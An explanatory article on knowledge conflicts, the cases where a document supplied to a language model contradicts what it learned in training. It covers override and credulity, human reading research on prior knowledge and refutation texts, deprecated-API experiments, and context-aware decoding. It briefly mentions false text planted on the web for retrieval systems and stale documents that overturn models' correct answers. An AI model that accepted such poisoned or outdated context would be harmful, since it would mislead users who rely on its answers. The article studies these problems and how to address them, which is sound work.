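# When should an AI model trust a document over what it already believes?

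## What happens when a document contradicts what a model has learned

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next. Developers train a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, to predict the next token of existing text. Each time it predicts badly, they correct the weights slightly. To predict well after "The capital of Hungary is", the network must give "Budapest" a high probability, so the weights come to encode many facts as a by-product, as Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* explains to the company's users. A model's learned knowledge is what it took in during training and can state without a document. Research papers mostly call this parametric knowledge (weights are also known as parameters) or simply memory.

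The other source is the context, meaning all the text a model receives at the time of use. It includes the user's question and the earlier conversation, and often documents, search results and instructions from whoever runs the service. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a working memory, separate from the text used in training. Current flagship models can take in about a million tokens, roughly the length of three copies of *Moby-Dick*. Reading a document doesn't change the model's weights, so the document influences the model only while it stays in the context.

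A model's training and the document in its prompt both influence the same prediction. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 models on a prompt taken from earlier work: "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". Training makes "Warsaw" more likely as the next word, while the sentence before the question makes "London" more likely. The model computes one set of probabilities over all possible next words, and the favored answer depends on whether P(Warsaw | prompt) is larger or smaller than P(London | prompt). Decoding the models' intermediate layers showed that the two candidates separated decisively only in the second half of the network. The balance between the two sources isn't fixed within a model. In one case, rewording the question changed the share of memorized answers by 95 percentage points.

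### Where the contradictions come from

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives that model's cutoff as April 30, 2026, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives June 2026 for a model released that September. Older models with earlier cutoffs remain in service; Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists one with a cutoff of July 2025. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of the men's football world champions. Argentina held the title from 2022 until they lost the 2026 final to Spain. A model trained before that final can be expected to name Argentina, and a newspaper report of the result placed in its context will contradict it.

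Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the common remedy for outdated knowledge. A search component fetches passages relevant to the user's question from the web or a private collection and adds them to the context, where the model can use them to write its answer. Developers can also edit individual facts in the weights or continue training on newer text. However, according to *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, a survey by Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), edits can make the model's knowledge inconsistent, and further training is expensive and can erase older knowledge. RAG avoids these problems by leaving the weights unchanged, so the outdated fact is still there when the model reads the new document. Contradictions are therefore normal in RAG, and a passage that corrects the model is among the most useful results a search can return.

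The document may also be wrong. Xu and colleagues name misinformation as the other main cause of such clashes, including false text planted on the web for search systems to find. A document that was accurate when written can also become outdated. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy in which official guidance reversed. In 2024, the US Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a decision that had required courts to defer to federal agencies for four decades. A 2020 legal guide that explains the *Chevron* rule was accurate when it appeared but will mislead anyone who relies on it for a case today. A model trained on later material may be more accurate than the guide.

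To tell whether a document contradicts what a particular model has learned, researchers first need to ask the model the question with no document attached and record its closed-book answer. *ReCon* (2026) follows this procedure and notes that different models can give different answers to the same question, so a passage that contradicts one model may agree with another. Because a single reply is weak evidence of what a model has learned, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026), in *Task Matters*, count something as learned only if the model gives the same answer across several wordings of the question and also rejects the alternatives. Without a closed-book check, a model that never knew the answer can appear to be deferring to the text. When Fouilhé and colleagues gave a false author for a book in the prompt, some small models almost never gave the memorized answer. Those models also got none of the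 authors right without the false statement, so they had no learned answer for the prompt to displace.

From here on, "knowledge conflict" means that the context contradicts what the model has learned. Xu and colleagues call this context-memory conflict and distinguish it from two related kinds. In inter-context conflict, parts of the context disagree with each other, as when two search results give different dates for the same event. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) is devoted to this kind. In intra-memory conflict, the model gives different answers to similar questions, which *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) traces mainly to disagreements in the training data.

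### One leaflet, three questions

Suppose a medicine's package leaflet gives a daily limit of 3 grams, but the texts a model saw in training gave 4 grams. Without the leaflet, the model answers 4 grams. A user then pastes the leaflet into the conversation and asks a question about it.

If the question is what limit the leaflet gives, the answer is 3 grams, even if the leaflet is out of date, misprinted or forged. What the model learned about the medicine's limit has no bearing on the answer, but the model still needs other learned knowledge to read the leaflet. For example, if the leaflet gives the limit as six tablets of 500 milligrams, the model has to multiply and convert units to get 3 grams.

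A user who asks "What is the limit?" wants to know about the medicine, so the leaflet and the figure the model learned are both evidence. If the regulator lowered the limit after the model's training cutoff, the leaflet is correct. If the leaflet is an old printing, the limit may have gone up since. The leaflet might also be for a different formulation. A model that can't tell which figure is right can still give the user both and suggest using the lower one until a pharmacist confirms the limit.

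When the user asks "Is the leaflet right?", the model can't use the leaflet's own figure to confirm it. It has to check the leaflet against another source, which in a conversation without a search tool means its learned knowledge. That knowledge doesn't prove that 4 is correct. A sensible reply would say that the leaflet differs from the limit widely published before the model's cutoff, and that knowing when the leaflet was printed would help explain the difference.

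The three questions can have different answers because understanding what a text states (comprehension) is different from believing it (acceptance). A pharmacist can read out a leaflet she knows is wrong. Psychologists have studied for decades how imperfectly human readers separate the two. Many ordinary tasks for language models require only comprehension. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, mention a summary of a controversial article and a clinical note that must record the symptoms a patient reported even if they make little medical sense. The standard for such tasks is faithfulness, which means that the answer agrees with the document it is meant to rest on, whether or not the document is true. Other tasks require judgment as well. Ahmed and colleagues stress that a model that has understood an old guideline perfectly must still determine whether the guideline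 applies when the question is asked.

Sun, Bai and Dredze kept the facts constant and changed the task. In one version, the model had to answer only from the passage, and in another, only from its learned knowledge, with the passage as a distraction. In a further version, it had to report the answer from each source and explain the contradiction. The same sentence could therefore be the right answer in one task and the wrong answer in another. Much of the earlier research had used only questions that the passage was supposed to settle, so any use of learned knowledge counted as a mistake.

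### Override and credulity

A model defers to a document when it gives the document's answer even though that answer contradicts what the model has learned. Whether it should defer depends on the question and the document, and it can err by deferring too much or too little.

Override happens when a model is asked what a text says and answers from prior knowledge instead. For example, the leaflet gives 3 grams, but when asked what it says, the model replies 4 grams. The user may take this for a quotation, and someone without the leaflet at hand can't catch the error. Zahraei and colleagues found the extreme form in summaries, where some models reported the opposite of what the source claimed without indicating the change. A summary passes their test if it reports the claim intact and then adds a separate, explicit disclaimer, so "the leaflet gives 3 grams, though other sources give 4" would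 be a faithful answer.

Credulity is accepting a document's false claim despite having good reasons to doubt it. Suppose the limit is 4 grams, but a leaflet says it is 3 grams. If the leaflet is dated fifteen years ago and stamped as superseded, a model that answers "3 grams" is being credulous. Without the date and stamp, the same answer would be an understandable mistake. Many experiments count how often a bad document turns a right answer into a wrong one, so their counts also include cases where the model had little besides its own contrary knowledge to make it doubt the document.

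The same model can make both errors, because reporting what a document says and judging whether it is true are different tasks. It can misreport a leaflet when asked for a summary, then trust a worse leaflet when asked for a dose. A developer who tries to fix one error can also cause the other, because the simplest remedies raise or lower the influence of the context in every case, regardless of what the user asked or how good the document is.

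A developer can instruct a model to follow the supplied document instead of its learned knowledge, but this can also make the model give up correct answers when the document is wrong. Ahmed and colleagues tested such an instruction with outdated documents, on questions the models had answered correctly on their own. Without the instruction, the documents overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. With it, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. Sun, Bai and Dredze found a similar trade-off when they added an explanation to a contradictory passage. The explanation helped models when the task was to answer from the passage and hurt them when the task was to answer from learned knowledge.

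Training a model to resist misleading hints can also make it worse at using correct ones. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) trained small models on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, using only questions that came with a misleading hint. Llama-3.2-3B improved from 54.4% to 63.3% correct when the hint was misleading, but fell from 78.5% to 56.4% when the hint was correct. The trained model scored 70.9% with no hint, so correct hints now lowered its accuracy, which suggests that it had learned to avoid hints in general. This is neglect of good evidence rather than override, since the model wasn't asked what the hint said, but it comes from the same blanket distrust. The loss on correct hints varied a lot between models. With the same training, Qwen3-4B gained 18 points on misleading hints and lost fewer than three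 on correct ones.

The choice of training examples helps explain this trade-off. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), drawing on earlier experiments, describes how training on many answers a model has already learned makes it rely more on memory, while repeated examples in which its memory is wrong make it rely more on the context. Neither set of examples separates reporting what a document says from believing it. If every example about leaflets rewards the answer printed on the leaflet, the training fits both lessons equally well. Only examples in which reporting and believing lead to different answers can separate them.

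### Four positions and what divides them

Researchers have measured how models handle conflicts between a document and what they have learned far more often than they have argued about how models should handle them. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) describes the question of when context should overwrite learned knowledge as underexplored. There are four possible positions on that question.

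There are four views of what a model should do when a document contradicts what it has learned. The first is that it should follow the document, because people supply documents to correct or replace what it learned in training. The second is that it should keep well-founded knowledge, so that a single page can't override what thousands of sources agreed on. The third is that it should weigh the document against its own knowledge by how reliable each is on the point at issue. The fourth is that the right source depends on what the user asked: the model should rely on the document if asked what it says, but weigh it against other evidence if asked what is true.

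Supporters of these positions could agree about the leaflet and still disagree about what developers should train for, because they may answer three factual questions differently. The first is whether current models defer to documents too much or too little. Training them to defer more does more good than harm if they mostly stick to outdated knowledge, but it is dangerous if they mostly accept whatever they read. The second is whether developers can train deference without making a model credulous. If they can, following the document is a much safer policy. The third is whether a model can tell which source is more reliable. Weighing sources depends entirely on this ability, and so does any rule that protects only well-founded knowledge, since a model that cannot recognize its own errors will keep them as firmly as the rest of what it has learned. Letting the request decide depends on this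 ability less when the user asks what the leaflet says, but just as much when the user asks for the limit.

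## How prior knowledge distorts what human readers take from a text

Readers use what they already know to make sense of a text, and this usually helps them. Recht and Leslie (1988), in *Effect of Prior Knowledge on Good and Poor Readers' Memory of Text*, gave 64 junior high school students a written account of half an inning of baseball. Half of the students knew a lot about the game and half knew little, with equal numbers of good and poor readers in each half. The students then re-enacted the play with figures, retold it, summarized it and sorted sentences from the passage by importance. Those who knew baseball did better on every measure. Poor readers seemed to gain as much from this knowledge as good readers did, although with 16 students in each group the study could have detected only a large difference.

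Prior knowledge becomes a problem when a text contradicts it, as experiments with schoolchildren documented in the early 1980s. An account of a baseball game, by contrast, contradicts little that a baseball fan believes.

### Children who kept their old answers

*Learning New Information from Text* (Lipson, 1982) compared average and poor readers of equal intelligence. The children read informational texts, then answered recognition questions, some about facts the text stated and others about facts it only implied. Lipson calculated the probability of a correct answer separately for points on which a child's prior knowledge was correct, wrong or missing. This requires knowing what each child believed before reading, just as identifying a knowledge conflict in a model requires knowing its closed-book answer.

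Both groups were better at learning entirely new information than at correcting wrong information. When the text contradicted what the children believed, they kept answering from the belief. They used the text only when they lacked the relevant knowledge or thought they did, and then their answers improved. The comparison is weakened because Lipson couldn't choose which facts the children had wrong, and facts that many children get wrong may also be harder to learn from any text.

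Alvermann, Smith and Readence (1985), in *Prior Knowledge Activation and the Comprehension of Compatible and Incompatible Text*, avoided part of this problem by varying what children did before reading. They gave 52 sixth-graders of average reading ability two science passages taken from existing texts. Preliminary tests had indicated that a passage on rattlesnakes fitted what such children believed, while a passage on sunlight contained counterintuitive information. Only some of the students recalled what they thought they knew about the topic before reading each passage. Afterwards, all the students wrote down what they remembered from the passages and took multiple-choice tests.

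On the sunlight passage, which conflicted with what students already knew, those who had called up their knowledge let it override the text. They did worse on measures of general comprehension and on those aimed at the counterintuitive points. On the rattlesnake passage, which was compatible with their knowledge, the two groups performed alike. Teachers often begin a reading lesson by asking a class what it already knows about the topic, but this study found no measurable benefit from doing so. The sample was small, and with only one passage of each kind, some other feature of the sunlight passage could have contributed to the result.

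Neither experiment shows why the children answered incorrectly. A child who answers a question about sunlight from an old belief may never have understood the sentence that contradicted it. She may have understood the sentence but forgotten it, or she may understand and remember it but not believe it.

### Contradictions that readers miss

Otero and Kintsch (1992), in *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text*, had people read short paragraphs that each contained two contradictory statements. Many of them missed the contradiction. In a later recall test, these readers often left out one or both statements, or added an explanation that made the two compatible.

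Otero and Kintsch explained the result with the construction-integration model, Walter Kintsch's account of how readers turn sentences into a coherent memory. *Discourse updating* (Richter and Singer, 2017), a review of research on how readers revise their understanding, illustrates the model with the sentence "The turtle ate lettuce." In the construction stage, the reader builds a loose network of ideas that includes the statement, a generalization (the turtle was feeding), links to earlier sentences, and associations that may be relevant (turtles are herbivores) or irrelevant (turtles walk slowly). In the integration stage, activation spreads along the links. Ideas with many connections gain activation, while poorly connected ones, such as the turtle's walking speed, lose it and drop out. The reader carries a few of the most active ideas forward to the next sentence.

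This process usually improves comprehension because it removes ideas that don't matter to the passage. It can also remove a statement that contradicts the rest of the passage, since that statement fits poorly with what the reader has already understood. In Otero and Kintsch's simulations, readers who missed contradictions processed the text normally, except that they exaggerated the extra weight all readers give to statements they consider important. They trusted too strongly either in their own interpretation of the text or in their prior beliefs. The simulations show only that this overweighting could have produced the observed pattern of recall.

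Warning readers doesn't remove the problem. Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982), in *The illusion of knowing*, told people to look for contradictions and put the contradictory sentences next to each other. Some readers still missed them and rated their own comprehension as high. Someone who judged these readers by how well they felt they had understood would have no reason to doubt their accounts of the text.

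### Remembering the text and understanding the situation

Psychologists distinguish what readers remember of a text from what they understand about its subject. Readers soon forget the exact wording. The ideas the text expresses, organized as the text presents them, form the textbase. The situation model is the reader's mental model of the subject, built from the text, inferences and prior knowledge. A patient who has read the leaflet from the previous section has a textbase that includes the statement "the daily limit is 3 grams." Her situation model is about the medicine, and she uses it to decide whether she can safely take another tablet tonight.

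Richter and Singer give some of the evidence that readers' memory of a text's sentences is different from their mental representation of what the text describes. People read a story that said a bear was older than a hawk and the hawk was older than a wolf. The story never compared the bear with the wolf, yet readers later confirmed that the bear was older than the wolf more quickly and accurately than they confirmed the comparisons they had read. Memory for the stated sentences can't explain this. It makes sense if readers had arranged the animals by age, because the bear and the wolf are furthest apart in that arrangement and so easiest to distinguish.

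In a series of studies, Tobias Richter and colleagues found that readers tend to build a stronger situation model from a text they agree with than from one they disagree with. The researchers call this the text-belief consistency effect. In most of the early studies, nearly all participants took the same side, so the text they agreed with might have been easier to understand. Karimi and Richter (2021) addressed this problem in *Text-belief consistency effects in L2 readers* by recruiting readers from both sides of a dispute.

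Karimi and Richter had postgraduate students of English-related subjects at three Iranian universities read about whether native or non-native speakers make better teachers of English. Five weeks before the experiment, 119 students rated ten statements about the issue. The researchers kept the 82 who completed the study and either clearly favored one side or were neutral. Every student read two English texts of about 800 words each, one for each side, and each text gave five arguments. Another 30 students had rated the two texts as similar in clarity, plausibility and interest.

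After each text, the students saw 24 statements and judged whether each one represented information from the text, without looking back. Eight of the statements paraphrased a sentence, eight followed from the text without appearing in it, and eight were distractors that did neither. Accepting paraphrases indicates a good textbase, and accepting the inferences indicates a good situation model. To correct for students who say yes to everything, Karimi and Richter scored each model as

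strength = z(share of correct statements accepted) − z(share of distractors accepted),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that one half becomes 0 and seven eighths becomes 1.15. The average scores for the situation model were as follows.

| Students' prior view | Text favoring native speakers | Text favoring non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers are better (24 students) | 2.36 | 1.71 |
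| Neutral (24 students) | 2.09 | 2.08 |
| Non-native speakers are better (34 students) | 1.82 | 2.36 |

Each side understood its own text better, and the neutral students understood both equally well, so the texts themselves can't explain the pattern. The differences are about one standard deviation, which psychologists consider large, but a prior view made a typical reader misjudge only about one more statement in eight on the opposing text. For example, a student who accepts seven of the eight inferences and one of the eight distractors scores 2.30, and a student who misses one more inference scores 1.82.

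Karimi and Richter found no sign of the effect in the textbase. Students recognized paraphrases of arguments they rejected about as well as paraphrases of arguments they accepted. An earlier experiment by Maier and Richter found better textbase memory for the text that readers disagreed with, perhaps because surprising statements stand out, but later studies did not consistently confirm this. On the available evidence, disagreement weakens readers' grasp of what would follow if the text were right much more than it weakens their memory of what the text said.

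That conclusion fits the children in the older experiments less well, because their prior knowledge also distorted their recall and recognition of the passages. The difference may come from the readers' age or the kind of belief. A child's idea about sunlight clashes with a particular fact in the passage, while a student who prefers native teachers can take in an argument for the other side without having to treat any sentence in it as false. The test also matters, because Karimi and Richter asked whether the text had contained the information, which leaves readers less room to answer from belief than a question about sunlight does.

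An experiment by Wilkes and Leatherbarrow (1988), which Richter and Singer describe, shows that readers can remember a correction without using it. Participants read a sequence of news messages about a warehouse fire. Early messages placed cans of paint and gas cylinders in the room where it started. For one group, a later message stated that the closet where these were usually kept had been empty that day. When asked about the fire, this group named the paint and gas as possible causes as often as people who had never seen the correction, even though they could recall it accurately. The belief came from earlier messages rather than lifelong experience, but it survived in the same way, as part of an explanation that the correction did not replace. In later work by Johnson and Seifert, the correction worked better when participants also learned that arson might have caused the fire.

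Studies conflict on whether people who know a lot about a subject are less prone to the text-belief consistency effect. In a 2005 experiment by Jennifer Wiley, readers with little knowledge recalled more arguments for their own side, while knowledgeable readers recalled both sides equally well. Abendroth and Richter, in *Text-belief consistency effect in adolescents' comprehension of multiple documents from the Web*, found the reverse among high school students. Knowledgeable students understood the texts they agreed with better than the other texts, while less knowledgeable students understood all of the texts similarly, and less well. In the Iranian experiment, readers with more knowledge built stronger situation models overall (a correlation of 0.43), but knowledge made no detectable difference to the bias.

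### Validation and what a reader's purpose changes

The text-belief consistency effect requires readers to detect, at some level, that a text contradicts their beliefs. They do this through validation, the routine checking of what they read against the earlier text and their own knowledge. Experimenters can observe validation without asking readers anything. People take longer to read that Mary ordered a cheeseburger if the story has introduced her as a vegetarian rather than a lover of junk food. *What you read vs. what you know*, a doctoral thesis on validation (Van Moort, 2022), gives an example in which the contradiction comes only from the reader's knowledge. Dutch participants, who know that their trains are yellow, read the sentence "the Dutch trains are white and very crowded." Recordings of their brain activity showed a larger N400, an electrical response associated with words that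 don't fit.

Readers seem to use partly separate processes to check a sentence against the earlier text and against what they already know. In an experiment with informational texts, van Moort and colleagues measured how long people spent on sentences that contradicted either an earlier sentence or common knowledge. The two kinds of contradiction slowed readers at different points. Working memory capacity, which is how much information a reader can keep in active use, affected only the checks against knowledge.

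Readers routinely check what they read, but they still miss many contradictions. In the experiments in *Text validation*, readers who had to judge whether sentences were consistent with a passage overlooked almost half of the inconsistencies. When the researchers turned the same sentences into direct questions, readers did about as well on the inconsistent ones as on the consistent ones, so they had the information they needed but had failed to apply it. The proposed explanation is that this checking begins as a fast, passive process, which can detect a mismatch and slow readers down without making them aware of the problem.

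Abendroth and Richter's two-step model of validation describes how readers respond to information that contradicts their beliefs. By default, they hesitate briefly, then read on without working the information into their situation model. This saves effort and may often be sensible, since noisy-channel accounts of language hold that a surprising sentence is sometimes just an error. In the optional second step, readers deliberately look for reasons why the claim might be true, draw inferences from it and compare it with other texts. Even readers with no wish to defend their opinions end up biased, because they give more attention to information they find plausible. This bias differs from choosing texts one expects to agree with, since it arises with texts that readers have already agreed to read.

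Eye-tracking experiments support the idea that the initial check is automatic. According to Abendroth and Richter, readers slowed down over information that contradicted their beliefs even when they weren't asked to judge it. They looked back at the opposing arguments more often when texts from the two sides alternated than when they read all the texts from one side first. In the experiment with high school students, each student read two texts on each side. Those who read one side at a time understood their own side better, while those who alternated understood both sides about equally well. Alternating the texts is a modest intervention that leaves the wording unchanged but puts the competing claims close together in the reader's mind.

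The influence of a reader's purpose is less certain. People who read to study spend more time on a text, draw more inferences and remember more than people who read for entertainment. Van Moort and colleagues tested whether purpose also changes validation. Participants read texts one sentence at a time, either for general comprehension or for study. Key sentences agreed or disagreed with the preceding text and with common knowledge. The instructions changed how people read in general, but the researchers found no clear evidence that purpose changed how readers responded to the contradictions. In a memory test the next day, those who had read for study remembered the key sentences better, except those that contradicted the preceding text.

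So a reader's purpose seems to affect mainly what they do after detecting a mismatch. Other instructions could still have stronger effects, since neither group in the experiment had to set its own knowledge aside, as someone must when asked only what a leaflet says. Van Moort also cites work by Singer and colleagues in which the reading task changed how much people relied on the story or on their own knowledge. Readers sometimes rely on the text so much that they absorb false statements they had the knowledge to reject. Automatic checking therefore doesn't prevent readers from accepting a text's errors or from distorting its meaning with their own knowledge.

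### Correcting the reader along with the text

Writers who expect their readers to hold a false belief can address it directly with a refutation text, which states the misconception, says that it is wrong and explains the correct view. An ordinary informational text gives only the correct view. In Richter and Singer's example, a refutation text on climate would begin with the idea that global warming has only natural causes, explain why this is mistaken, and then present the human causes with the scientific evidence.

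Refutation texts are usually thought to work because the old belief and the correction are active in working memory at the same time, which is called co-activation. With an ordinary text, readers may or may not recall the old belief when they reach the sentence that contradicts it. A refutation text brings the belief to mind without effort from readers, so they are likely to notice the inconsistency. It then supplies a plausible alternative, which the correction in the warehouse fire experiment lacked.

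Kendeou and van den Broek (2007) looked for this process in students reading about Newtonian mechanics. The students thought aloud in one experiment and had their reading timed in another. Richter and Singer report that students with misconceptions slowed down at the critical sentences of a refutation text, which pointed out their mistake, and drew more inferences from their knowledge than students without misconceptions did. These differences did not appear with a comparable ordinary text. But what students remembered varied with their prior knowledge for both texts.

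Co-activation also helps explain how the exercise used by Alvermann and colleagues could backfire. Their students brought their ideas about sunlight to mind before reading, when nothing marked those ideas as wrong. People tend to find an idea more plausible when it feels familiar or comes easily to mind, so rehearsing a misconception can strengthen it before they read the correction. Whether activation helps or harms seems to depend on its timing and on whether the misconception is explicitly rejected. *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues, 2024) mentions an experiment in which people who took a knowledge test before reading did better than those who didn't, although such a test may also bring misconceptions to mind. Activating prior knowledge is therefore not always harmful, and the sunlight result is too small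 a basis for advising teachers against it.

The old belief doesn't disappear after a successful correction. A leading theory of refutation texts, the Knowledge Revision Components framework, assumes that information stored in long-term memory stays there, so the correct idea has to become more active than the old one each time the subject comes up. Experiments with a story about Mary, a vegetarian who orders a cheeseburger, support this. Readers still slow down at the order even when the story has said that she is no longer a vegetarian. In an experiment by Kendeou, Smith and O'Brien (2013), the slowdown vanished when the story added that she had given up the diet on her doctor's advice. An explanation gives the new idea its own connections in memory, which a bare denial does not.

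Danielson and colleagues combined 76 studies with 10,265 participants, published between 1986 and 2021, to measure how much refutation texts help. Each study compared a refutation text with another text on the same scientific content, such as a plain exposition, a narrative or a persuasive essay, so the gain is what refutation adds to a text that already contains the right information. They reported this gain as Hedges' g, the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples.

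For accurate beliefs, g was 0.37 when the researchers compared scores after reading and 0.36 when they compared improvement from before to after. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.37 means that the average reader of a refutation text does better than about 64% of those who read the other text. Inaccurate beliefs fell by a similar amount. The seven studies that measured attitudes showed no reliable change in them, nor did the studies that measured emotions. The analysis found no sign that repeating a misconception in order to reject it commonly strengthens it by making it more familiar, which was an older worry. Published studies reported somewhat larger improvements than unpublished ones (0.40 against 0.22), a difference that could be due to chance.

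Danielson and colleagues call the advantage consistent because none of the 26 characteristics they examined, including the topic, the length of the text and the reader's education, explained why some studies found a larger effect than others. But they estimate that 95% of effects in comparable settings would lie between −0.53 and 1.26, so some texts would do worse than a plain exposition. The average gain of 0.37 is good evidence that the method works in general, but it is a poor predictor of how well a particular text will work.

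The evidence on how long the advantage lasts is also mixed. Across the studies, the time between reading and testing did not measurably affect it, but results vary more between individual experiments. In one, which corrected myths about autism among teachers, speech pathologists and other professionals, the advantage was clear straight after reading but later faded. In another it shrank but remained, and in a third it was present six months after instruction.

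Most of the readers in these studies were college students. Only four of the 68 studies that compared scores after reading involved elementary school children, with an average gain of 0.28. The three that measured children's improvement gave an average of 0.21, with a margin of error that easily includes zero. The early experiments found prior knowledge overriding the text in children, so the evidence for the remedy is weakest in the group where the problem first became clear. The analysis also left out lessons in which students discuss the text with a teacher or each other, which is how a school would normally use such a text.

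How much a refutation can change depends on what the false belief is connected to. Richter and Singer draw on work by Michelene Chi, who found that people often give up a single false belief quite easily when someone refutes it directly. But a child who thinks the earth is flat also has to revise related ideas, including gravity and the cycle of day and night, and a single correction leaves most of them unchanged. Chi considered mistakes about the basic category of a thing the hardest to change. A student who thinks heat is a substance, for example, can learn to repeat that it is a process and still reason about it as something that flows from one object into another.

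## The case for following the document

Like Lipson's schoolchildren, a language model can read a text that corrects an old belief and still answer from that belief. Researchers who build document-based systems usually treat this as an error to remove. Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, write that a passage may report recent events, contain information only the user has, or contradict a fact the model learned, "and the answer should still come from it."

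The case for following a document is strongest when someone has supplied it for a reason. A patient who pastes a leaflet into a conversation could have asked about the medicine without it, so including it shows which source she wants the model to use. She may also know things about the leaflet that the model can't see, such as that it came from the box she bought this morning. A company that connects a model to its own manuals has made a similar choice, and its staff are responsible for what the manuals contain.

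The document is often newer than anything the model learned. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* page, the model's knowledge cutoff is March 2026, but in some domains its knowledge may stop at January 2025. A user who knows the official cutoff therefore can't be sure how old the model's information on a given subject is. A model that relies on its memory instead of the document will repeat outdated facts and may reject true reports of recent events, as some chatbots have done.

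A model can't learn from training what a private document such as a tenant's lease says, but it does learn what leases usually say. If most leases require 30 days' notice and this one requires 45, a tenant who is told 30 may give notice too late.

Answers tied to a document are also easier to check. The patient can look for "3 grams" on the leaflet, and if it isn't there, she knows something went wrong. An answer from the model's weights gives her no page to check. When an answer mixes the two sources without marking them, the reader can't tell which sentences the document supports.

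Finally, people need a way to correct the model. A user who gets a wrong answer can normally supply better information and ask again. If the model silently replaces that information with what it learned in training, supplying it again won't help, and the user can't change the model's weights. If the document is wrong, its owner can fix it, which will improve later answers based on it.

### A library that has changed

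For years, programmers using pandas, a Python library of ready-made code, could add rows to a table with a method called `append`. Version 2.0, released in 2023, removed that method, and programmers now use a function called `concat` instead. A model that learned pandas from older code will tend to write `append`. If the user has pasted in the current documentation and the model writes `append` anyway, the program stops with an error.

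Documentation has an authority that a medicine leaflet lacks, because the library's developers decide which functions exist. The call fails in version 2.0 no matter how many programs in the training data used it. A user who still runs an older version would need the older documentation, so the model can also infer from the document it is given which version to write for.

In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) tested whether models act on this kind of information. They gave two standard sets of Python exercises to Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Each model first solved an exercise without extra information. The researchers then set the same exercise again, with a notice that a function used in the first solution no longer existed. If that solution had used `sorted`, for example, the notice could state that the latest version of Python had removed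 `sorted`. Another type of notice also named a replacement, `new_sorted`, which worked identically. A third type stated that an operator, such as the plus sign, had been removed.

The table shows how often the second solution still used the old function or operator. The middle row excludes solutions that used both the old function and its replacement.

| Notice | 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
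|---|---|---|---|
| Function removed | 95% | 84% | 83% |
| Function replaced by a named one | 83% | 76% | 52% |
| Operator removed | 95% | 92% | 89% |

Even the largest model kept calling the removed function in most cases. Naming a replacement made it more likely to comply, but the resulting code worked less often. Of the programs that switched completely to the new function, 55% worked, compared with 81% of those that avoided a removed function when no replacement was named. The 8-billion-parameter model used both the old function and the new one in 14% of its solutions.

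These percentages can't be applied to current models reading real documentation. The three models are small and well behind today's, and the notices were invented single sentences. Some announced the removal of basic parts of Python, such as the plus sign, which a human programmer might also doubt. The experiment does show that a model can ignore a short, clear notice even when it comes with the task.

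In the same study, the 8-billion-parameter model accepted a false statement about a country's capital less than 1% of the time and one about an Olympic winner 77% of the time. Bae and colleagues attribute the difference to how common the facts are in training data. If code follows the same pattern, models will be slowest to accept changes to the most widely used functions, and those changes affect the most programs.

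### How developers make a model defer

The simplest way to make a model defer is to instruct it to use only the document. When that isn't enough, developers can change how the model chooses its words, adjust its internal state as it runs, or train it further.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding, which changes how the model chooses words. They were concerned with cases like that of a LLaMA model that read that Argentina had won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, then answered that it had won two. Their method runs the model twice at each step, once with the document and once without it. Each run gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, which the model would normally convert directly into a probability. Context-aware decoding first combines the two scores:

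score = (1 + a) × score with document − a × score without document

The number *a* sets how strong the adjustment is, and at *a* = 0 the model behaves as usual. Larger values favor tokens that the document has made more likely and penalize tokens the model would have favored without the document.

In the leaflet example, treat each answer as a single token and suppose that the scores are as follows.

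| Answer | With the leaflet | Without it | Combined, at a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 grams (leaflet) | 2.0 | 0 | 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 0 = 3.0 |
| 4 grams (learned) | 2.5 | 4 | 1.5 × 2.5 − 0.5 × 4 = 1.75 |

Without the adjustment, the learned answer scores half a point higher than the leaflet's answer, "3 grams", even with the leaflet in the prompt. It led by 4 points before the leaflet was added, so the leaflet shifts the scores by 3.5 points. The method amplifies this shift, giving "3 grams" a lead of −0.5 + 3.5*a*, which is positive once *a* exceeds one seventh. If these are the only two possible answers, the probability of "3 grams" rises from 38% to 78% at *a* = 0.5 and to 95% at *a* = 1.

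If a document has no bearing on the question, it leaves the scores unchanged and the formula has no effect. But the formula doesn't depend on whether the document is true, so a forged leaflet would get the same boost as a true document that shifted the scores by the same amount.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on NQ-Swap, a standard set of knowledge conflicts. Each item pairs a real question with a document in which the answer has been replaced by another name of the same kind. A model that follows the altered document should give the new name. With *a* = 1, LLaMA-30B did so 37.7% of the time, up from 9.6%. Its accuracy on the unaltered documents also improved, from 23.8% to 34.0%. FLAN-T5 XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, started higher and gained less, rising from 73.0% to 77.1% on the altered documents. It fell from 85.5% to 82.5% on the originals, which were part of its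 training data.

Lee and colleagues retested context-aware decoding on six newer models with up to 14 billion parameters and found that it still helps. It raised their average score on altered passages from 60.3 to 68.1 but lowered it on ordinary passages from 74.7 to 72.6. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) points out that the method also runs the model twice for every token, which doubles the computation.

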